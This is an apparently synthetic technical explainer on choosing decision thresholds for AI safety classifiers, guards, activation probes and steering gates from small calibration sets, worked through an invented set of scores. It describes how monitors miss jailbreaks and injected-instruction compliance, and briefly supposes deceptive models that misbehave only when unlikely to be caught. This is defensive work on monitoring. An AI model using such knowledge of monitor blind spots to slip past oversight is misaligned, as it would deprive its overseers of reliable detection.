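# Setting a safety classifier's decision threshold from very few labeled examples

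## What a decision threshold does and why it often rests on few examples

A decision threshold is a cutoff that turns a classifier's score into a decision. Many systems that guard language models against misuse, or watch them for misbehavior, use a classifier to score each input and act on the input only if its score passes the threshold. Developers usually train the classifier first, then choose the threshold by checking how the classifier scores a set of labeled examples, called the calibration set. This set must not include training examples, because a classifier tends to separate the classes better on examples it trained on than on new ones.

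In safety work, the calibration set may contain only ten to a hundred examples, few enough that a single one can determine the threshold.

The classifier gives each input x a score s(x), and a higher score means a more suspicious input. The system flags x when s(x) exceeds the threshold t, so an input that scores exactly t passes.

### Four ways a score becomes an action

The most familiar case is a guard classifier, a model that reads a conversation and blocks text. Anthropic uses guards against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the threshold of one such guard so that it would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real user chats. In a later version, they put a classifier that needs less computation in front. It passes whatever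 it flags to the stronger one, so a false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computation but the user never notices it. They could therefore set the first-stage threshold low. They fitted it to attacks instead of ordinary traffic, so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks from internal testing, and about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage.

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, the vectors the model computes while producing an output. Since the model computes them anyway, the probe adds very little computation. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini. When a probe's score exceeds the threshold, the system can run a countermeasure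 instead of continuing with the answer. The researchers also tried two thresholds. Requests that score below the lower one pass, those above the upper one count as attacks, and a prompted language model classifies the rest. Sending about 8% of requests to the language model gave a lower error than either classifier alone, though with wide error bars.

Then there are gates on steering. Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations while it runs. A vector for refusal makes the model refuse more, and if developers add it to every input the model also refuses harmless requests. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, added a condition:

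h′ = h + f(sim(h, proj_c h)) · α · v

Here h is the model's hidden state, v is the refusal vector and α is its strength. The vector c represents a class of prompts, such as hate speech, and sim is the cosine similarity between h and its projection on c. The step function f equals 1 when the similarity exceeds a threshold θ and 0 otherwise, so even for prompts very close to θ, the refusal vector is either added at full strength or not at all. Lee and colleagues found θ by a grid search that also chose the layer and whether similarity above or below θ should trigger the steering.

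A gate can also change the activations on both sides of its threshold. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, add a harmfulness direction to the activations when the score is above the threshold and remove it when the score is below. A misplaced threshold then does more damage, because a harmful prompt that scores below it loses some of the signal that would have led the model to refuse. Fereidouni and Sajjad (2026), in *GAPS*, gate each dimension of the hidden state separately, steering it only when its current activation fits the unwanted concept better than the wanted one.

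An activation cap looks similar but behaves a little differently near the boundary. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found a direction v that tracks how far a model is in its usual role as a helpful assistant, and they keep the model from drifting too far from that role with this update:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

The term ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of the hidden state on v. If it is at least τ, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If it is lower, the update adds just enough of v to bring the projection up to τ. For example, if v has length one, τ = 2 and the projection is 1.5, the update adds 0.5 v. (Low projections are the suspicious ones here, so under the convention that high scores are suspicious, the score is −⟨h, v⟩ and the threshold is −τ.) The correction grows from zero with the distance past the threshold, so an activation that barely crosses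 it barely changes, whereas a gate would apply its full correction. The cap's threshold also rests on far more data than the others. Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of 912,000 sampled projections, so no single sample could have moved it noticeably. They cut harmful responses to a set of jailbreaks by nearly 60% without hurting performance on capability benchmarks. A developer who set τ from a percentile of only thirty projections would have a much less reliable threshold.

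### A small set of scores

The following scores are invented for illustration. A guard has scored twenty harmless inputs:

.04 .06 .07 .09 .10 .11 .13 .14 .16 .17 .19 .21 .22 .24 .27 .29 .32 .36 .41 .78

and eight harmful ones:

.38 .55 .62 .70 .74 .81 .88 .93

A threshold determines two rates. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the classifier flags, and the detection rate is the share of harmful inputs that it flags. Together, these rates are the threshold's operating point. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never reduce it.

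| Threshold | Harmless inputs flagged | Harmful inputs flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| .78 | 0 of 20 (0%) | 3 of 8 (37.5%) |
| .41 | 1 of 20 (5%) | 7 of 8 (87.5%) |
| .36 | 2 of 20 (10%) | 8 of 8 (100%) |

The three thresholds in the table are the largest, second largest and third largest harmless scores. Values defined by their rank in a sorted sample like this are called order statistics. A common rule is to set the threshold at the largest harmless score, so that there are no false alarms on the calibration set. The threshold is then .78, and the guard catches three of the eight harmful inputs. It misses four others, at .55, .62, .70 and .74, because of one harmless input. If the developer hadn't collected that input, the same rule would have set the threshold at .41, and the guard would have caught seven.

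The twenty-eight numbers don't show whether .78 is an outlier or the first of a class of harmless inputs that score high. If it is an outlier, a threshold of .78 needlessly misses half of the possible detections. If there is such a class, a threshold of .41 would cause regular false alarms. The percentages in the table are also only rates in this sample, and the rates on future inputs may be quite different. Working out what such a small sample can guarantee about those future rates requires a separate calculation.

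### Good ranking does not make a good threshold

Papers on safety classifiers tend to report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which doesn't depend on a threshold. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Random ranking gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

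The example has 8 × 20 = 160 pairs of one harmful and one harmless input. The harmful input at .38 outscores eighteen of the harmless ones, those at .55, .62, .70 and .74 outscore nineteen each, and the top three outscore all twenty. The harmful input therefore scores higher in 18 + 76 + 60 = 154 pairs, which gives an AUROC of about .96. Without the harmless input at .78, the count is 151 of 152, or about .99. Including that input lowers the AUROC by only about .03, although it lowers the detection rate from 87.5% to 37.5%. The AUROC changes less because it gives every harmless input the same small weight, whereas the threshold rule uses only the largest harmless score.

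Gaps of this kind occur in real monitors. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested probes on AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether an agent carries out instructions planted in a tool's output. One probe had an AUROC of .92, but at a threshold meant to keep false alarms within 5%, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the planted instruction at least once. The two figures are not exactly comparable, because the AUROC is for single attempts and the detection rate is for cases of up to ten attempts each, and 38 cases is a small sample. But Gao also found a smaller gap on a benchmark of high-stakes inputs, where each input counts once. There the AUROC was .957 and the detection rate at the 5% setting was 64%.

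AUROC and detection at a low false-positive rate can move in opposite directions. When Gao retrained a monitor to optimize only the region where false positives stay below 10%, its AUROC fell from .934 to .918, but at the 10% setting detection rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and false alarms dropped from 8.7% to 6.7%. This was an exploratory run on test data whose results Gao had already seen, and a variant aimed at 5% made detection worse, so it doesn't show that the method reliably helps. It is still enough to rule out choosing a monitor by AUROC alone. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends that evaluations of jailbreak detectors report the detection rate for each family of attacks at a stated low false-positive rate, with AUROC as a supplement.

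Scores may also shift up or down between datasets even if their ranking holds, which changes how many unsafe prompts a fixed threshold catches. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in the XSTest test set caught between 19% and 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, because the OR-Bench prompts received lower scores overall.

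In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with Jev, a commercial model that answers questions about a text with probabilities. On benchmarks for ten kinds of alignment failure, including sycophancy and power seeking, one generic question reached a median AUROC of .886 without any task-specific training. But the probabilities did not provide a ready-made threshold, because Jev's average probability differed from the true share of failures on each benchmark. They therefore fitted a threshold on ten labeled items. This helped where the default cutoff of .5 flagged too few items, but slightly lowered accuracy on the benchmarks with the most carefully checked labels. Ten items is about as small as a calibration set gets, and people use sets this small for several reasons.

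### Why there are so few labels

A threshold often rests on few examples simply because the behavior it is meant to detect may be rare. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) consider a developer who has thousands of examples of a model behaving well and perhaps one to three confirmed cases of misalignment. Training may have removed most of the bad behavior, or the model may be deceptive and misbehave only when it is unlikely to be caught. Tyagi and Heimersheim want to prepare for the second possibility. With so few positive examples, they did not hold any back for validation in their main experiments. The same shortage makes it hard to set a threshold, which should be done with examples that were not used to train the classifier.

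Independent harmless examples of the right kind can also be scarce, even though raw chat traffic is plentiful. In the four settings that Gao studied, the calibration sets held 372, 100, 69 and 23 independent harmless units. Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, had 10,000 WildChat prompts for setting the thresholds of guards built for chat, but they were studying instructions to robots and had to make their own data for those. A language model wrote 75 harmful reasons for ordinary kitchen tasks, each with a harmless counterpart. After checks for preserved intent and a plausible scene, 51 were left. They note that their probe thresholds rest on few harmless examples and are noisy.

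Labeling also takes expertise. A question about how attackers got into Equifax in 2017 is ordinary security education, but it shares most of its vocabulary with a request for help with a break-in. Kramár and colleagues had cybersecurity specialists curate and label both the short attack prompts and the harmless lookalikes, and specialists' time is limited. Labels from rules or other language models take less of that time, but somebody has to check them too. Guo and colleagues assembled 44 benchmarks and counted the labels of only 11 as validated.

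Labeled examples are also scarce when a classifier is applied to a new language. Aziz and colleagues tested three models in 23 languages and found that refusal of harmful prompts fell from 87.9% in languages with a lot of text online to 43.9% in languages with little, such as Khmer and Yoruba. The harmfulness direction still separated harmful from harmless prompts in most of these languages, but the harmful prompts scored lower, so a threshold set on languages like English could be wrong for them. One or two labeled examples per class in the new language often improved the classifier, though the full steering experiment used 32 per class. New attacks pose a similar problem and leave less time to collect examples. *Rapid Response* (2024) reports experiments in which defenders saw a single example of each jailbreak strategy. Fine-tuning a guard on that example, or writing a text pattern to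 match it, cut the attacks' success rate more than fifteenfold, but the text patterns were markedly less effective against variants.

The last reason is mainly a shortage of difficult examples, rather than of examples overall. People who write calibration examples by hand, or prompt a model to write them, tend to produce clear cases. Lee and colleagues, for example, generated 4,050 harmful prompts across 45 categories for their harmfulness condition and paired each with a random everyday instruction. Such pairs are well suited to finding a direction in activation space but are a poor guide to setting a threshold, because a threshold matters most for the inputs near it, and everyday instructions are rarely near it.

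More examples of the same sort do not fix this problem. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds on 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, aiming for a 5% false positive rate. On real user prompts, one detector then flagged 12% to 27% of harmless inputs, depending on the language model it was attached to. In the invented example, a developer who wrote twenty plainly harmless prompts would probably not have written the one that scored .78. The highest harmless score would then have been near .41, and the guard would have caught seven of the eight harmful inputs, but the false alarms would have shown up only after deployment.

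## Choosing which error to limit and what counts as one example

Before looking at any scores, a developer should decide which error to keep below a fixed limit and what counts as one example. Otherwise, they can make whichever choices make the classifier look best.

### Limiting false alarms or limiting misses

With a single threshold, a developer can usually control only one of the two error rates. The Neyman-Pearson approach keeps the rate of the more serious error below a chosen level, then makes the other as low as possible. The developer sets the threshold from the scores of harmless examples to limit false alarms, or from the scores of harmful examples to limit misses. In the invented set of scores, a 5% limit on false alarms gives a threshold of .41, while allowing no misses requires a threshold below .38.

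The argument for limiting misses is that they can do far more damage than false alarms. *Non-splitting Neyman-Pearson Classifiers* (2021) gives the example of cancer tests, where a false alarm causes anxiety and extra medical bills but a miss may lead to the patient's death. Limiting misses also makes sense when a false alarm does little harm, as at the first stage of Cunningham and colleagues' two-stage guard.

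The main argument for limiting false alarms is that harmless traffic is often plentiful, so a developer can measure a low false-positive rate fairly precisely, even before seeing a single attack. A limit on misses depends on the few harmful examples. With eight of them, each miss changes the measured rate by 12.5 percentage points, so a limit of 5% allows no misses in the sample. Attackers also rewrite their prompts to get past a guard, which ordinary users have no reason to do, so future attacks may not resemble the collected ones. For a guard that blocks ordinary traffic, it therefore usually makes sense to limit false alarms and report the measured detection rate without guaranteeing it.

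The error without a limit can then be large. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) leaves some inputs undecided so that it can control both error rates among the rest. In the invented set, a guard could pass every input scoring up to .36, flag every input scoring above .78 and send the others to a reviewer. It would make no errors on the sample, but the reviewer would get seven of the twenty-eight inputs.

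### How rare harm makes most flags wrong

Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is harmful, and a guard catches 90% of harmful inputs and flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 inputs, the guard flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of its 1,089 flags, or about one in twelve, are correct.

In general, if π is the share of inputs that are harmful (the base rate), d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

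precision = d·π / (d·π + f·(1 − π))

Catching more of the harmful inputs barely improves this figure when harm is rare. Even if the guard caught every one, only about one flag in eleven would be correct. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would make nearly half of the flags correct. In 2000, Stefan Axelsson made this point about detecting computer intrusions, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine-learning detectors still had false-positive rates of around 1 in 100. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) applies the formula to language models that judge whether a text has a hidden intention, and their precision had already collapsed at a base rate of 5%.

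A small calibration set hides the problem because so many of its examples are harmful. At a threshold of .41, seven of the eight flags in the invented set are correct. With the same detection and false-positive rates but a base rate of 1 in 1,000, only about one flag in 58 would be correct. At .78 the sample contains no false alarms, so the formula gives a precision of 100% at any base rate, which is clearly unrealistic. *SITO* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial text-safety service, avoids this by calculating precision from the lower confidence limit for the detection rate and the upper limit for the false-positive rate.

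How precisely the false-positive rate must be known depends on what happens after a flag. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) consider a security team that receives 50,000 emails a day, 1% of them phishing. A false-positive rate of 1% sends about 500 legitimate emails a day to the analysts, and 1.5% sends about 750. Twenty or even a hundred harmless examples are too few to distinguish reliably between those two rates.

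### Setting the threshold from costs

Instead of fixing a limit, a developer can put a price on each error. Let C_fp be the cost of a false alarm, C_fn the cost of a miss, and p the probability that a particular input is harmful. Flagging the input has an expected cost of (1 − p)·C_fp, and passing it has an expected cost of p·C_fn. Flagging is cheaper when

(1 − p)·C_fp < p·C_fn, or equivalently p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

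*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this rule from a general table of costs. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should flag any input with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, the cutoff is 80%.

The rule requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that of all the inputs with a score of .01, 1% really are harmful. Calibration depends on the base rate, so a score that is calibrated on a balanced dataset is far too high for ordinary traffic. Elkan shows how to correct it, provided that the mix of inputs within each class stays the same. In terms of odds, the correction is

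new odds = old odds × (odds of harm in the new population / odds of harm in the old one)

A score of 0.9 on a balanced dataset means the odds that the input is harmful are 9 to 1. If only 1 input in 1,000 is harmful, the odds become 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%. Even if a miss counts as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should let that input pass.

A few dozen examples cannot show whether a score is calibrated. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that the score only has to be calibrated at the cutoff, because ranking is enough to decide inputs above or below it. But a small set has very few examples near the cutoff. In the invented set, only three inputs score between .35 and .45. Two are harmless and one is harmful, which is compatible with almost any probability of harm. To check a probability of 1%, a developer would need several hundred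 labeled inputs with about the same score to expect even a handful of harmful ones.

Standard recalibration methods don't guarantee a false-positive rate either. Bista and colleagues tried temperature scaling, which adjusts all scores with one fitted number, and isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function. The language model Claude Sonnet 4 had given their emails only eleven distinct scores. Both methods led to the same decisions as the uncorrected threshold, flagging 4% of legitimate emails when the target was 1%.

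A developer without calibrated probabilities can still try several thresholds and keep the one with the lowest weighted sum of error rates on labeled examples. Kramár and colleagues did this for their Gemini probes, giving a weight of 50 to the false-positive rate on ordinary prompts and a weight of 5 to the rate of missed attacks. A weight on an error rate combines how bad each error is with how often it can occur, so the larger weight on false positives doesn't mean that they considered a false positive worse than a missed attack. If 1 prompt in 1,000 were an attack, these weights would imply that one missed attack is about 100 times as bad as one false positive.

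Kramár and colleagues first gave misses a weight of 1, then raised it because the probes missed too many attacks. With the probe design they used for most later experiments, the higher weight cut misses on short attack prompts from 16.7% to 8.6% and raised false alarms on ordinary short prompts from 0.2% to 0.7%.

A hard limit on false alarms means the developer does not have to estimate the harm of a missed attack, which may be close to guesswork. Gao chose a limit partly because the experiments did not measure the burden of reviewing or blocking. The limit needs a safety margin, however. *Imbalanced classification* (2020) notes that a threshold that exactly meets the limit on the sample has a substantial chance of exceeding it on future inputs, and that the size of the margin depends on the number of harmless examples.

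### The unit on which an alarm is counted

The false-positive rate of a system that monitors an agent can be measured per step, per attempt or per task. If the system scores every step and a single flag stops the task, users experience the per-task rate, but the developer may have measured the per-step rate.

If the monitor flags a harmless step with probability p, it leaves the step alone with probability 1 − p. Over n independent steps it raises no alarm with probability (1 − p)^n, so the probability of at least one false alarm is

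1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 5%, this probability is 22.6% for five steps, 40.1% for ten and 64.2% for twenty. A monitor that meets a 5% limit on each step would therefore interrupt about two in five harmless ten-step tasks.

Steps in the same task are rarely independent, since they share a prompt and much of their context. Without assuming independence, the rate per task can lie anywhere between p and the smaller of n·p and 1. It equals p if every task has false alarms at all of its steps or at none, and n·p if no task has more than one. For ten steps at 5% each, the range is 5% to 50%.

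To keep the rate per task below 5% however the steps depend on each other, the developer can limit the rate per step to 0.5%. Assuming independence would allow only slightly more, about 0.51%. But if false alarms tend to cluster in a few tasks, 0.5% is much stricter than necessary, and the monitor will miss more harmful steps as a result. Gao's method avoids this by taking the highest harmless score in each unit, here a task, and setting the threshold on those maxima, which already reflect any dependence between steps. Each task then counts as one example, so 200 steps from twenty tasks provide only twenty examples. Since longer tasks have more chances to produce a high score, the calibration tasks should be about as long as the real ones.

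The right unit depends on how the system will run. Gao treated up to ten attempts at one AgentDojo task as one unit, to test the monitor for systems that retry. Results varied sharply with the number of attempts. A system that runs each task once, or stops at the first alarm, would need its own calibration.

### Why paraphrases count as one example

Developers often enlarge a small set by paraphrasing its prompts or sampling several responses to each. This adds rows but little information about new prompts. Suppose a developer adds four paraphrases of the harmless input that scored .78, and all four score about the same. At a threshold of .41, the measured false-positive rate rises from 1 in 20 (5%) to 5 in 24 (21%), although the developer has learned nothing about any other harmless prompt.

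Survey statisticians measure the loss with an effective sample size, the number of independent examples that would give an equally precise estimate:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

Here n is the number of rows, m is the number of rows per group, and ρ is the correlation within groups. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, defines ρ as the share of the total variance that lies between groups. Suppose the twenty harmless scores came from four prompts with five paraphrases each. If paraphrases of one prompt were no more alike than different prompts, ρ would be 0 and the effective number of examples would be 20. With ρ = .5, the denominator is 3 and the effective number is 6.7. With ρ = 1, additional paraphrases of a prompt add no information, so the effective number is 4.

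Even moderate correlations can substantially reduce the effective sample size. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, ρ was .258 with 20 responses per prompt, so 2,400 responses were equivalent to only 407 independent ones. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that with 25 prompts per family, a correlation of .1 reduces the effective sample to 29% of its nominal size.

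Attacks can depend on each other even when their wording differs. If an expert tries a hundred prompts and adapts each one to the result of the last, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. Kaur also shows how reports can mix up units. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 gives four harmful results out of 328 prompts, but Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, so readers can't tell from these figures what share of responses were harmful, which matters more to users.

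The effective sample size is only an approximation, because it comes from the variance of an average. It does not describe how the largest score in a sample behaves, and Kaur warns against using it in exact binomial confidence intervals, which need a whole number of independent trials. Keeping one score per family is simpler when setting a threshold. If that score is picked at random, the results can be used to estimate how often the guard will flag a new prompt. If it is the family's highest score, they can be used to estimate how often the guard will flag at least one version of a new prompt.

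A developer who wants to keep every row can use the method in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023). Standard distribution-free methods assume exchangeability, meaning that swapping calibration examples with future ones would not change their joint distribution. Paraphrases break this assumption because two versions of one prompt resemble each other more than either resembles the next user's prompt. The hierarchical method assumes only that groups are exchangeable with each other and that rows are exchangeable within each group.

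### How hand-picked examples shift both edges

Independent examples can still be unrepresentative. Hand-picked examples tend to be clear cases, so their highest harmless score is usually too low and their lowest harmful score too high. Suppose the developer of the invented guard had left out the ambiguous inputs (the harmless ones at .36, .41 and .78 and the harmful ones at .38 and .55). The highest harmless score would then be .32 and the lowest harmful score .62, and any threshold between them would appear to make no errors.

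The damage depends on which error the developer limits. A threshold at the harmless edge, .32, would be too low and flag three of the twenty harmless inputs in the full set. A threshold just below the harmful edge, such as .61, would be too high and miss two of the eight harmful ones.

A threshold that works on clear cases can still flag most legitimate requests that share a topic with harmful ones, as Schwarz (2026) shows in *The Entanglement Wall*. For each of five language models, Schwarz trained a probe on plainly harmful requests and everyday instructions, then set its threshold at the fifth percentile of scores on 100 other harmful requests, so that it would catch about 95%. On new requests from the same harmful collection, the probes caught 94% to 98%, and they flagged at most 1.2% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which are written to sound dangerous. Schwarz then tested the probes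 on 70 pairs of requests, each with one harmful and one legitimate request on the same topic. The probes caught at least 94% of the harmful requests but also flagged between 69% and 99% of the legitimate ones.

Other types of probe, trained on the same data with thresholds set the same way, had the opposite problem. They flagged at most 21% of the legitimate requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. Better thresholds alone would not have fixed the original probes. When Schwarz chose new thresholds on some of the pairs and tested them on the rest, the average of the two error rates was still 23% to 33%.

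Real traffic is a better source of harmless examples, but the choice of traffic matters too. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), thresholds that flagged 1% of 10,000 WildChat prompts flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of real chats. Raising the thresholds to flag only 1% of the LMSYS prompts led to more misses. The guard model WildGuard missed 177 of 344 test requests at the WildChat threshold and 258 at the LMSYS threshold.

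The way examples get their labels can similarly bias a sample of real traffic. Bista and colleagues note that confirmed legitimate emails come from automatic clearance, analysts' reviews or customers' confirmations, none of which produces a random sample. For example, if an earlier version of the same classifier cleared the emails, the set will contain few legitimate emails with high scores, and a threshold based on it will be too low. Bista and colleagues recommend matching the mix of calibration examples to the inputs the system will face. A developer can also label a random sample of all traffic, so that the harmless inputs most likely to cause false alarms have a fair chance of being included.

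## Placing the threshold at an extreme, a quantile or a midpoint

After choosing which error to limit and collecting independent examples, a developer needs a rule that turns the examples' scores into a threshold. The common rules set the threshold at the most extreme score in a class, at a percentile, at a fixed number of standard deviations above the mean, or midway between the two classes. On the invented set of scores, these rules give thresholds from .43 to .78 and catch between three and seven of the eight harmful inputs.

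In the formulas below, b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ … ≤ bₙ are the harmless scores and a₁ ≤ a₂ ≤ … ≤ aₘ are the harmful ones. In the invented set, n is 20 and m is 8. The highest harmless score, b₂₀, is .78, and the lowest harmful score, a₁, is .38.

### The rules and what they assume

The simplest rule puts the threshold at the largest harmless score:

t = bₙ

Placing the threshold just above the highest harmless score requires no harmful examples and no assumption about the shape of the distribution. The developer must trust, however, that the highest-scoring harmless example is labeled correctly and resembles inputs that the guard should let through. On the invented set, this gives the earlier threshold of .78, which catches only three of the eight harmful inputs. A developer who wants to limit misses can instead put the threshold just below the lowest harmful score. At .37, the guard catches all eight harmful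 inputs and flags two of the twenty harmless ones.

A percentile rule aims for a particular false-positive rate α:

t = Q(1 − α)

Q(p) is the value that separates the lowest share p of the harmless scores from the rest. The rule assumes that the sample is large enough to locate that value. By the usual calculation, the 99th percentile of the twenty harmless scores is .71, and the guard catches four harmful inputs with the threshold set there. The 95th percentile is .43, and the guard catches seven with that threshold.

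Another rule uses the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores:

t = mean + k · SD

This rule assumes that the standard deviation is a reliable guide to the upper tail. If the scores follow a normal distribution, only about 0.13% lie more than three standard deviations above the mean, but for a distribution of unknown shape, the share can be as high as 10%. The harmless scores have a mean of .218 and a standard deviation of .167, so k = 3 gives a threshold of .72, and the guard catches four harmful inputs. The outlier at .78 alone accounts for 59% of the sum of squared deviations, which raises the standard deviation and therefore the threshold.

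With ten or fewer harmless examples, a threshold three standard deviations above the mean is never below the largest score. This is because no score can lie more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations above the mean of its own sample, and this limit is 2.85 for n = 10.

The result also depends on the scale of the scores. Some classifiers output probabilities and others output log-odds, ln(s/(1 − s)). Converting between the two doesn't change the ranking. But if the developer converts the twenty scores to log-odds, applies the same rule and converts the result back, the threshold is .815 instead of .72, and the guard catches only two harmful inputs. A threshold set at the largest score would not change, because the same example has the largest score on either scale.

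Finally, a developer with examples of both classes can use the midpoint between their edges:

t = (bₙ + a₁) / 2

If all harmful examples score higher than all harmless ones, the midpoint is the threshold farthest from the nearest example of either class. A support vector machine, a classifier that maximizes the gap between classes, would choose the same point. But the midpoint rule isn't designed to achieve any particular error rate, and it assumes a gap. In the invented set, the classes overlap between .38 and .78. The midpoint, .58, produces one false alarm and two misses.

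| Rule | Threshold | Harmless inputs flagged | Harmful inputs flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest harmless score | .78 | 0 of 20 | 3 of 8 |
| Mean plus three standard deviations | .72 | 1 of 20 | 4 of 8 |
| 99th percentile | .71 | 1 of 20 | 4 of 8 |
| Midpoint | .58 | 1 of 20 | 6 of 8 |
| 95th percentile | .43 | 1 of 20 | 7 of 8 |

All of these thresholds except the largest harmless score flag the same harmless input, the one at .78, so each has a measured false-positive rate of 5%. The sample has no harmless scores between .41 and .78, so it can't be used to compare false-positive rates within that range. The 95th percentile looks best in this table because it catches the most harmful inputs, but a developer who picks .43 over .72 for that reason is assuming that few future harmless inputs will score between them.

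### A high percentile of a small sample is nearly the maximum

A high percentile of a small sample depends on only one or two scores. By default, NumPy and SciPy, the standard numerical libraries for Python, calculate percentiles by linear interpolation. They sort the n scores, number them from 0 to n − 1, and go to position (n − 1)p, where p is the percentile written as a fraction. If that position lies between two scores, they take an average of the two, weighted by how close the position is to each.

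For the 99th percentile of the twenty harmless scores, the position is 19 × .99 = 18.81. The second largest score, .41, is at position 18, and the largest, .78, is at position 19. The result is

.19 × .41 + .81 × .78 = .71

so the largest score has a weight of 81%. The eighteen lower scores matter only because they are part of the count. The developer could replace all of them with any other values up to .41, and the threshold would still be .71.

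In general, the largest score has the weight

w = 1 − (n − 1)(1 − p)

and the second largest has the rest, as long as w is not negative. For the 99th percentile, that is the case for samples of up to 101 scores. The weight of the largest score is 91% with ten scores, 81% with twenty, 51% with fifty and 1% with a hundred. For the 95th percentile, only the top two scores matter in samples of up to 21. With twenty scores, the weight of the largest is 5%, so the 95th percentile is essentially the second largest score. Choosing between the 95th and the 99th percentile of twenty scores therefore mostly means choosing between the second largest and the largest.

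The percentile's name is also misleading about the false-positive rate. With twenty harmless scores, a threshold between the top two flags one of them, or 5%, even if the developer calls it the 99th percentile. The measured rate can only be a multiple of 5%, so a sample this small can't show where the top 1% of harmless inputs begins. With 1,000 harmless scores, ten are above the 99th percentile.

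### Different software gives different percentiles

Linear interpolation is only one way to define a percentile. SciPy offers nine standard conventions, and Eurostat's *Detailed algorithms* lists two more. They all give about the same value on large samples. But on the twenty harmless scores, the 95th percentile ranges from .41 to .76 depending on the convention, and the number of harmful inputs the guard catches falls from seven to three.

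| Convention (name in SciPy) | Rank, counting from 1 | 95th percentile | Harmful inputs flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| inverted_cdf | 19 | .41 | 7 of 8 |
| closest_observation | 19 | .41 | 7 of 8 |
| interpolated_inverted_cdf | 19 | .41 | 7 of 8 |
| linear (default) | 19.05 | .43 | 7 of 8 |
| averaged_inverted_cdf | average of 19 and 20 | .595 | 6 of 8 |
| hazen | 19.5 | .595 | 6 of 8 |
| normal_unbiased | 19.61 | .64 | 5 of 8 |
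| median_unbiased | 19.65 | .65 | 5 of 8 |
| weibull | 19.95 | .76 | 3 of 8 |

The conventions differ in which percentile they assign to each score in the sample. The default treats the lowest score as the 0th percentile and the highest as the 100th, as if no future input could score higher than the sample's maximum. This errs in the wrong direction for a safety threshold, because it makes high percentiles too low and causes more false alarms than the developer intended.

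The Weibull convention instead treats the i-th lowest of n scores as the percentile i/(n + 1), so the highest of twenty is only at about the 95th. This is because, if a new harmless input is exchangeable with the twenty, each of the 21 scores is equally likely to be the highest. The new score exceeds the largest of the twenty with probability 1/21, or 4.8%, and the second largest with probability 2/21, or 9.5%. A developer who wants 5% false alarms and uses the default therefore gets nearly twice as many on average.

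NumPy's documentation calls the median-unbiased convention "probably the best method" when the shape of the distribution is unknown. Its percentile estimates don't systematically run too high or too low. That is sensible for describing data, but a developer who has promised to stay below a limit usually wants to err toward a higher threshold.

For the 99th percentile of twenty scores, seven of the nine conventions return the maximum, .78, while the default and interpolated_inverted_cdf both give .71. Excel's PERCENTILE.EXC function also uses the Weibull convention, but it returns an error when it can't interpolate, as happens for a 99th percentile with fewer than 99 scores. The error is arguably more helpful than a number, since it shows the developer that the sample is too small to estimate that percentile.

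SciPy also has the Harrell–Davis method, which takes a weighted average of all the scores. For the 95th percentile of twenty scores, it still puts about 62% of the weight on the largest. This gives a threshold of about .63, at which the guard catches five harmful inputs.

Reporting the threshold's rank is clearer than reporting a percentile. "The second largest of twenty harmless scores" means the same thing in every program and shows how little data the threshold is based on. A developer who uses a percentile should state the convention used to calculate it and the sample size.

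### A midpoint from 115 completions

In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) use a midpoint of percentiles in training. They train an adapter, a small set of additional weights, that makes a fine-tuned language model describe a behavior it has learned. One of their test models answers in French whenever a prompt contains a certain trigger. The adapter should make this model say in English that it sometimes switches to French, but the model may start answering in French instead.

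To discourage this, they find a direction in the model's activations that separates coherent English descriptions of a behavior from responses that act it out. During training, they penalize the adapter whenever the cosine similarity between an activation and this direction falls below a floor τ. They set the floor separately for each layer:

τ = ½ · (99th percentile of enacting completions + 1st percentile of describing completions)

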